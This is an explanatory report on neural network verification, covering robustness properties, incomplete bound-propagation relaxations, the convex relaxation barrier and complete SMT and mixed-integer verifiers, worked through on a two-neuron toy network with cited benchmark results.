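# Complete and incomplete neural network verification, and what certified bounds guarantee

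## What a verifier is asked and what its answers mean

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, whereas ordinary testing counts errors on a sample. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about it, such as that no small change to a certain photograph alters its label, and searches for either a proof or an input that refutes the statement. Complete verifiers can settle every such question if they have enough time. Incomplete verifiers are usually faster but may stop without an answer. The guarantee behind a published figure depends a good deal on which kind of verifier produced it and how researchers counted the missing answers.

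### The network and the query

For this purpose a network is just a function N that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of the pixels and returns one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The computation runs through layers. In their survey of the field, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer as

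zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where zᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before, Wᵢ is a table of weights and bᵢ a list of constants. So each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and then applies a simple nonlinear step σ, the activation function. The activation function that matters most in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training fixes the weights and constants, and the verifier takes them as given.

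*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training verifiable networks, gives a very small example. Its toy network computes y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input lies between −1 and 1. One verification query is whether y is at least 0 for all of these inputs. It is, because x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 2. Another is whether y is at least 1 for all of them. It is not, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 0. Both queries can be answered by hand because the network has only one ReLU.

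Testing every allowed input is impractical for real networks. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may move up or down by at most two brightness steps out of 255, there are up to 5³⁰⁷² different pictures, even counting only whole steps. That number has more than 2,100 digits.

The general query has the same shape as the toy one. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, write it with an input set P and an output set Q:

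for all x in P, N(x) lies in Q.

A statement of this form is called a property. In their paper, P and Q are polytopes, meaning regions defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. Many requirements can be written this way, such as that a controller's output stay within safe limits for every sensor reading in some range.

The most studied property is local robustness. For an input x₀ with correct label l and a radius ε, P is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀, and Q is the set of outputs in which l scores higher than every other label. The usual distance is ℓ∞, the largest difference in any single coordinate, which makes P a box in which each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. One practical reason for this choice, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that the ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ distances lead to linear constraints. The box is therefore popular partly because it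 is convenient, and not because anyone has shown that it captures the changes a camera or an attacker would actually make.

Verifiers mostly work with a rewritten version of the question. Define the margin at an input x as the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival:

h(x) = min over j ≠ l of ( N(x)ₗ − N(x)ⱼ ).

The margin is positive exactly when the network picks l (a tie counts as a failure). Local robustness, a property of infinitely many inputs, therefore holds if and only if the minimum of h over P is above zero. *SoK*, a review of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), sets the problem up this way, with a separate minimisation for each rival class, so a ten-class problem becomes nine minimisations. Other properties can be handled similarly. If Q is a list of inequalities, the quantity to minimise is the smallest margin by which any of them holds.

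In practice, people write these queries in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal grammar and semantics for it. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself. For example, a simple query in the paper puts bounds on ten inputs and asserts that output Y0 is less than or equal to output Y1. If no input meets all of the assertions, Y0 is always greater than Y1 within those bounds, which is the property someone wanted to prove.

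### The possible answers

VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition, and its rules give a fair picture of how people pose these questions in practice. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Leaving crashes aside, a tool can end in four ways:

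- **Proved:** the property holds for every input in P.
- **Counterexample:** the tool returns an input in P whose output falls outside Q.
- **Unknown:** the tool finishes without a verdict.
- **Out of time:** the limit arrives first.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very simple counterexample. If f(x) = x and x is within 0.1 of 1, the input 0.99 refutes the claim that the output is always at least 1, because f(0.99) = 0.99.

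Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a bare "proved" can't be checked this way. The competition's organisers generally do not know the true answer to an instance beforehand, so when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They accept its answer only if its input breaks the property when they run the network themselves. The scoring also encourages caution, since a correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

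A verifier is **sound** if every "proved" answer it gives is true. It is **complete** if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds and finds a counterexample to every property that fails. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but never proves anything.

Definitions vary from paper to paper. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it predicts every true property to be true. Taken literally, this would include a program that always answers "proved". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) is stricter. It requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, and a sound one to give only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Liu and colleagues treat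 finishing in finite time as a third requirement, separate from soundness and completeness. The definition of completeness above is close to that of Boetius and colleagues. Whether "sound" should also cover counterexamples matters less, because they are easy to check.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it is given enough time. That time is finite but can be longer than anybody will wait, because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. If a complete verifier hits its time limit, the user knows no more than if an incomplete one had answered "unknown".

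An incomplete verifier typically computes a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of computing the smallest margin exactly. If that bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the property holds. But if the true minimum is 0.3 and the verifier can only guarantee that it is at least −0.2, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is robust at this input. Complete verifiers resolve such cases by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each piece again.

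### Failed attacks and failed proofs

Attacking the network to look for counterexamples takes less computation than running a verifier. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the box, steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, moves back into the box if it has left, and repeats. Attackers usually restart it many times from random points. AutoAttack, a widely used package, combines several attack strategies.

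A successful attack proves that the property is false, but a failed one shows only that the margin was positive at the points the attack visited. The smallest margin among those points is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the true minimum can still be negative. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) accordingly describes attacks as giving only a heuristic upper bound on a model's robustness.

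Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that strong attacks can miss counterexamples even in small networks. They trained 26 networks to misclassify ten chosen points each, by a margin small enough that the errors would not stand out, while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD at 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept only the planted points in regions where every attack had failed. That left 206 of the 260 points, although the networks had only 10 to 75 input numbers, few enough that one might expect such a thorough search to find them all.

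Zhou and colleagues examined why attacks missed the planted errors in two of the networks, and found that the errors lay in very thin regions. In one network, the box had a radius of 0.5, and moving a counterexample by about 0.00026 was enough on average to restore the correct label. These networks were built to hide errors from attacks, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary networks contain errors like this. It does show that a counterexample can exist even when a long, well-equipped attack fails to find one. Similarly, *CTBENCH* notes that defences that had looked solid often failed once attackers adapted to them.

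Li and colleagues point out that when a verifier fails to certify an input, either the network is not robust at that input or the verifier's bound is too loose. An answer of "unknown" does not distinguish between these cases, so it is a mistake to read it as "unsafe".

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows that a network can withstand attack on most images even when a verifier can prove almost none of them robust. It reports results for two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The first was trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by an attack to cause errors. AutoAttack failed to break it on 72.41% of the test images, but its certified share was approximately zero. The second network's training also rewarded outputs that a verifier can easily bound. It withstood AutoAttack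 on slightly fewer images, 68.39%, but the verifier proved robustness on 65.08%.

The two networks clearly differ in how easy they are to verify, but the attacks don't show that the second is vastly more robust, as the certified column would suggest if read as a measure of safety. The "approximately zero" is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds, even though it was complete. The first network's true robustness on those images is therefore still unknown.

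### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Researchers get a figure for a whole network by running the same query around each input in a test set and counting the results, which they can do in three ways.

**Robust accuracy** is the true share of test inputs on which the network is correct and locally robust. **Certified accuracy** is the share on which a verifier has proved local robustness. **Accuracy under attack** is the share on which the network is correct and a given attack found no counterexample. For a sound verifier,

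certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a sound verifier has proved an input robust, then it is robust, so the proved inputs are a subset of the robust ones. If an input is robust, there is no counterexample for an attack to find, so the robust inputs are a subset of those that survive the attack. Dividing the size of each set by the size of the test set gives the inequality, provided all three figures refer to the same network, test inputs, distance and ε. Only the first subset relation depends on the verifier being sound. An unsound verifier can report a certified accuracy above the true figure.

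Only the middle quantity belongs to the network alone. The left one changes with the verifier and its time limit, and the right one with the attack. The gap between the two outer figures is the undecided share: inputs with neither a proof nor a counterexample. (An input that the network gets wrong before anyone perturbs it is its own counterexample, so it never counts as undecided.)

Papers use the term "certified accuracy" in two ways. Li and colleagues, like Melis and colleagues, mean the share of test inputs that a verifier proved robust. Tao and Thakur's Definition 4.1 instead defines it as the percentage of test inputs on which the network *is* locally robust, without mentioning a verifier. This is the same quantity as robust accuracy. When they check a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, they say they can compute only a lower bound on certified accuracy because the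 verifier they use, DeepT, is incomplete. Under the first definition, they wouldn't need a lower bound, because they could count the inputs DeepT proved robust.

*CTBENCH* falls somewhere in between, counting an input if the network is robust on it and "there exists a sound verifier" that certifies this. Read literally, the verifier condition adds almost nothing, because complete verifiers exist in principle for ReLU networks and one of them would eventually certify every robust input. But the benchmark's figures come from one particular verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, so they are certified accuracies in the first sense. *CTBENCH* also defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of robust inputs but measures it with attacks, which can only overestimate that share.

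In this report, certified accuracy means the share of inputs proved robust, and robust accuracy means the share that are actually robust, even where a cited paper uses different terms. Before any editing, DeepT certified 60 of the 66 sentences in one of Tao and Thakur's test collections, so certified accuracy on those sentences is 60 out of 66 and robust accuracy is at least that high. The other six may also be robust, because DeepT's failure to certify them doesn't show that they aren't.

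## How incomplete verifiers bound a network's output

The exact smallest margin is hard to find because every ReLU puts a bend in the function. To get a lower bound on it, an incomplete verifier replaces the set of values a layer can take with a simpler set, called a relaxation, that contains all of them and perhaps some that the network never produces. The minimum over the larger set is never above the true minimum, but the extra values can make it much lower.

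A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ:

f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

Let f be the margin, so that the property is f(x) > 0. When x is negative, both neurons output zero and f is 0.25. When x is positive, f is 0.25 − x + 2x, or 0.25 + x. The true minimum is therefore 0.25, the true maximum is 1.25, and the property holds everywhere. This calculation treats the two signs of x as separate cases, which is easy with two neurons. But the number of cases can double with every neuron added, and incomplete verifiers are designed to avoid splitting the problem this way.

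Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. Both neurons in f are unstable, with input ranges [−1, 1] and [−2, 2]. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that in larger networks, usually only a small minority of neurons are unstable for any given input set.

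### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value and ignores everything else. For a weighted sum of inputs xᵢ, each between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lower bound is

b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the negative weights)

and the upper bound swaps lᵢ and uᵢ. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The verifier repeats these two steps from the input to the output, which is the most basic form of bound propagation.

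In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(2x) lies in [0, 2]. The lowest value of f that these ranges allow is 0.25 − 1 + 0 = −0.75. Reaching it would require x = 1 for the first neuron and x ≤ 0 for the second. No single input meets both conditions, but interval bounds include this case because they are computed for each neuron separately, ignoring the shared input.

Interval arithmetic loses precision even without a ReLU. When x is in [−1, 1], it bounds x − x by [−2, 2], although x − x is always zero. Mao and colleagues point out that the other relaxations they study all treat the weighted sums exactly and lose precision only at the ReLUs.

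Intervals are attractive because they take little computation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the computation grows with the square of a layer's width for interval bounds and with the cube for zonotopes and linear bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that intervals can be quite weak on networks in general but become tight on networks trained using them, so the method is more useful than the example suggests.

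### Linear bounds

A better idea is to bound each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Zhang, Weng and colleagues built the verifier CROWN on bounds of this kind in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Another verifier, DeepPoly, uses the same kind for ReLU.

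The verifier works backwards from the output. It starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those neurons, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. The verifier substitutes those sums, collects terms, and does the same again until only the network's inputs are left. It then has coefficients A and a constant c such that f(x) ≥ A·x + c throughout the input set. On a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

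A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the example, ReLU(x) has coefficient −1, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 goes in. ReLU(2x) has coefficient +1, so its lower line 2αx goes in. This gives

f(x) ≥ 0.25 − (x + 1)/2 + 2αx = −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x

and the smallest value of this over [−1, 1] is −0.25 − |2α − 0.5|.

Unlike interval arithmetic, this calculation keeps x in both terms, so the two contributions can partly cancel. The line for the first neuron is too high and the line for the second is too low, both by amounts that depend on x, but the calculation does not account for how these errors are related.

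To draw the lines, the verifier needs l and u for every neuron, and it finds them by running the same backward procedure once for each earlier layer. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the network's depth, but the method needs no optimisation solver. Zhang and colleagues reported computing bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

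### Zonotopes and the choice of slope

A zonotope is what results from making the two lines parallel, with α = u/(u − l). The neuron's output can then be written as

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(2(u − l)) and −1 ≤ e ≤ 1.

Each unstable neuron adds one unknown, e, which stands for the position between the two parallel lines. All later quantities are weighted sums of the inputs and these unknowns. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the verifiers Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify all use this parallel-line relaxation.

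For the two neurons in the example, λ is 0.5, and the sum comes to

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x − 0.25e₁ + 0.5e₂

with a minimum of −0.75, at x = −1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1. So the zonotope does no better than intervals here. It keeps the shared x but treats e₁ and e₂ as independent. In fact they are always equal, because both work out to 2|x| − 1.

Zonotopes usually do much better than in this example. At an unstable neuron, the parallel lines are −lu/(u − l) apart, while a constant upper bound can be too high by as much as u. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier Neurify, which uses the parallel lines, with their earlier method, which tracked linear expressions but switched to constants at each unstable neuron. The parallel lines removed 59.64% more of the overestimation on average.

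CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. It sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which makes the area between the lower line and the ReLU as small as possible. On two large networks, Zhang and colleagues found that this rule raised the certified radius by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin, but the computation took about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

But a line that fits its own neuron well can give a loose bound on the output. In the example, u equals |l| for both neurons, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1, and the lower bound on f drops to −1.75, which is 1 lower than the interval bound. (Both slopes give the same area here, and choosing α = 0 instead gives −0.75.) The same rule gives an upper bound on f of 1.25, which is exact. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, which a rule based only on l and u can't account for.

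α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, as training does with weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the bound will still be sound. In the example, starting from α = 1, the bound rises steadily as α falls and peaks at α = 0.25, where it is −0.25. It can't go higher because at x = 0 the expression −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x equals −0.25 for every α.

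Optimising the bounds takes much longer than computing them in a single pass. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, ran α-CROWN on a network with tanh activations and 100 images of handwritten digits. Before optimisation, it verified 10 images in 18.5 seconds. With 20 gradient steps for each bound, it verified 20 images in about an hour.

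### The triangle relaxation

Linear bounds use one lower line at a time, but the ReLU lies above two of them, y = 0 and y = z. Keeping both, along with the upper line, gives

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where y is the neuron's output. These three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The verifier writes down the inequalities for every unstable neuron together with the exact equations for the weighted sums, and hands the whole list to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest margin that satisfies all of them.

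For f, the solver minimises 0.25 − y₁ + y₂ subject to y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 2x and the remaining inequalities, which don't affect the answer. The minimum is −0.25, at x = 0, y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0. The network can't produce this point, because the first neuron's true output at x = 0 is zero, but the point satisfies every inequality. The verifier therefore answers "unknown" to a true property, even though the solver uses the same x for both neurons and the triangle around each neuron is the smallest convex region containing that neuron's possible input-output pairs.

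| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Zonotope | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's slope rule | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Triangle | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| True range | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The ranking in the table depends partly on this particular network. In general, if the methods start from the same ranges for the earlier layers, Li and colleagues rank zonotopes as looser than linear bounds with free slopes, and those as looser than the triangle. The triangle takes more computation because the solver handles the whole network at once and must run again for each range l to u to make those ranges equally tight.

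### Activation functions other than ReLU

Many current networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as GELU in the language models GPT and BERT. The backward procedure works for any function that lies between two known lines. Zhang and colleagues found such lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions by drawing tangents and chords. Finding them is harder when the slopes are optimised, since each new slope needs an offset that keeps the line on the correct side of the curve.

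SLiR, the method Kern and colleagues propose, calculates that offset directly. For an activation function σ and a chosen slope m, the upper line is mx + b with

b = the largest value of σ(x) − mx for x between l and u.

In other words, the method slides a line of slope m upwards until no part of the curve lies above it. The lower line uses the smallest value instead. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] with m = 0.5, the formula gives b = 0.5, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2, as in the example. For functions such as tanh, a short formula lists the few points where the largest value can occur. For the others, SLiR first uses a known limit on the curve's steepness to enclose it between two chains of straight segments, then slides the lines against those chains. It builds the chains once, before the gradient steps begin, so trying a new slope takes little computation.

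Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. That figure matches the result for one of the twelve combinations of network and activation function in their main comparison, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits that uses LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x). With each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, SLiR verified 86 of 100 images, and the best earlier method verified 11. Attacks found no counterexample for 95 of the images, so SLiR left 9 undecided. SLiR took 6,940 seconds in total, and the earlier method took 114.

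SLiR gained little or nothing in the other tests. On the digit network with GELU, it verified 75 images and the best earlier method 73, and with Swish both verified 76. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 1/255, SLiR verified at most two more images than its best competitor, and with Swish it verified one fewer. No method verified any CIFAR-10 images on the LiSHT network, though attacks failed on 56. The large gain came where earlier tools had no good lines for the function. For functions they already handled well, SLiR mostly saves the work of deriving bounds by hand. The activation functions that both tools support take 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR.

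### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can bring linear bounds up to the triangle's result, as they do for f, but the gains from this approach are limited. Salman and colleagues put the methods described so far into one framework. Each method encloses every activation function in a separate convex region and then minimises the margin, exactly or approximately. For ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no method in the framework can beat the triangle relaxation with the tightest ranges it can obtain for the earlier layers. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

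Some verifiers use duality instead. They replace the equations that describe the network with penalties for violating them, and every choice of penalty weights gives a valid lower bound on the margin. These methods face the same barrier, even though they can start from the true ReLU equations instead of triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the best bound of this kind equals the best bound from the convex regions.

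They then measured how much the barrier costs in practice. This meant solving separate linear programs for the range of every neuron, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and had been trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. Their results at ε = 0.1, restated as accuracies, were:

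- A fast dual method certified 28.66% of the test images.
- The full triangle relaxation certified 38.41%.
- An exact solver, with a limit of an hour, certified 65.63%.
- The PGD attack failed to break 84.14%.

The exact solver shows that the network is robust on at least 27% of the test images where the best possible triangle relaxation can't prove it. By comparison, replacing the fast method with the full relaxation gained less than 10 percentage points.

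In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest radius they could certify for ten images from each of two datasets. On digit networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, that radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD first found a counterexample. This is weaker evidence, because PGD may have missed closer counterexamples. The barrier matters much less for some networks. On a network with the same architecture but trained to suit a relaxation, the triangle relaxation certified 82.76% of images, while the true robust accuracy was 85.55%.

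### Relaxing more than one thing at a time

The barrier applies to methods that enclose each ReLU as a function of its single input z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) avoid it while still handling one neuron at a time. They treat the neuron's output as a function of all the values that feed into z, and find the smallest convex region that contains that function's graph.

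A good test case is the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂ and allows the neuron to output up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the whole expression is 1.5. The relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues includes the extra inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the correct bound of 1. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function.

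The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, but a fast procedure can find one that a given point violates, if one exists, so the verifier can add inequalities only as needed. In experiments, a version that used only backward substitution certified more than the full triangle relaxation did. This method wouldn't help with f, because each neuron in f has only one input and the triangle is already the smallest region.

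For f, the verifier has to relax the two neurons together. Their inputs are x and 2x, so their outputs always satisfy y₂ = 2y₁. The smallest convex region that contains all the true combinations of x, y₁ and y₂ therefore satisfies this equation too, and on that region

0.25 − y₁ + y₂ = 0.25 + y₁ ≥ 0.25.

This is the true minimum, and the property is proved. The equation rules out the false point from the triangle relaxation, where y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.

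The improvement depends on using the relationship between the two inputs. If the verifier had only the ranges [−1, 1] for one input and [−2, 2] for the other, the smallest joint region would be the two triangles combined, and the bound would be −0.25 again. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, over a box of independent ranges, the best convex relaxation of a whole ReLU layer treats its neurons separately.

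The first practical method of this type, k-ReLU, computes a joint region for each group of at most k unstable neurons. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports a comparison in which k-ReLU certified 506 input regions and RefineZono, a verifier based on single-neuron relaxations, certified 316. The groups have to be small because k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states. According to Li and colleagues, the computation required by multi-neuron methods ranges from that of ordinary linear bounds to exponential in the size of the network, depending on how many joint inequalities the user allows.

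With unlimited computing power, a large enough group always gives the exact answer for networks with a single hidden layer, like f. Mao and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for deeper networks, even if the verifier computes the smallest convex region for an entire layer at once.

The paper's example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer, after its ReLUs, outputs a pair (u₁, u₂). The possible pairs fill the triangle where u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1, plus two spikes that run along the axes from the triangle to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over the possible pairs is 1. But the set of possible pairs isn't convex, and any convex region that contains it also contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the tips of the spikes, where the rest of the network outputs 0. A verifier that works layer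 by layer can't remove this point later, because the inequalities for later layers don't involve the original inputs. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues show that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, there is a network on which a relaxation spanning that fraction at a time fails by an arbitrary amount. They prove this by inserting layers that copy their input between the two parts of a network like the one above, until no block containing that fraction of the layers can cover both parts. They extend the result to other activation functions, including tanh, and suggest calling it the universal convex barrier. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how loose multi-neuron bounds are on networks that people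 actually train.

Mao and colleagues also prove two ways around the limit. The first is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes, adding neurons that carry the original inputs forward to the last layer. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is then exact, though computing it may be intractable. The triangle has no such remedy, as the proof about the larger of two numbers shows. The second is to divide the input set into pieces on which the output of every layer stays convex, and bound each piece separately. For f, one cut at x = 0 is enough, because both neurons are linear on either side of it.

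## How complete verifiers settle a query and what this costs

One cut at x = 0 settles the example f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x). The function equals 0.25 for x ≤ 0 and 0.25 + x for x > 0, so the verifier can prove the property without relaxation.

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks all rely on the fact that once every neuron is assumed to be either active (z ≥ 0) or inactive (z ≤ 0), the network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Linear programming can then find the smallest margin exactly. Such a set of assumptions is usually called an activation pattern. A network with N ReLUs can have up to 2ᴺ patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025), which is far too many to try one by one, so verifiers use SMT solving, mixed-integer programming, or branch and bound to avoid checking most of them.

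### SMT solving

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a family of methods for deciding whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier writes down what a counterexample would have to satisfy. For f, the conditions are

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(2x), 0.25 − y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0

and the property holds if no values of x, y₁ and y₂ meet all of them.

A general-purpose SMT solver treats each ReLU as an either/or condition and may have to try every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, by treating a neuron's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU condition. The solver repairs violated linear conditions first, then violated ReLUs, until every condition holds or it finds a contradiction.

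Repairs alone may go on forever, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains. In the example, x = 0, y₁ = 0.25 and y₂ = 0 satisfy the linear conditions but break the first ReLU, because ReLU(0) is 0. Setting y₁ to 0 repairs the ReLU but breaks the output condition, and raising y₁ back to 0.25 to repair that condition breaks the ReLU again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and, after five repairs to the same one, splits the query into two cases, one with that neuron active and one with it inactive. In this example, both cases immediately lead to a contradiction.

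Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer splits than the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns that 300 ReLUs allow. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, and splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the state of the rest.

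For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

SMT solvers also learn from contradictions. Suppose a solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo splits eight, seven and six together, because changing them would not remove the contradiction. Many solvers also record the combination of choices that failed, so that they don't repeat it elsewhere in the search. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 competitors, combines this learning with bounds from relaxations. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, continues the simplex-based approach.

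### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

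If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and since y ≥ z, z must be at most 0. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z, and z must be at least 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need the binary variable a, because a single linear equation describes each of them.

Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns these constraints back into the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver usually starts with this relaxation and then forces the fractional variables to whole numbers. In the example, the relaxed minimum of −0.25 lies at x = 0 and y₁ = 0.5, which requires a₁ = 0.5, so the solver tries a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1. With a₁ = 0, y₁ is 0 and the margin is 0.25 + y₂, which is at least 0.25. With a₁ = 1, y₁ equals x and y₂ is at least 2x, so the margin is at least 0.25 + x, which is also at least 0.25 because x can't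 be negative in this case. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete without fixing the second neuron's variable.

The solver can run much faster when l and u, the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input, are tight. Tjeng and colleagues first compute these bounds with interval arithmetic, then use linear programming only for neurons that interval arithmetic can't show to be always active or always inactive. On one digit classifier, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

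The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the size of the network does. These are averages per image for three digit networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

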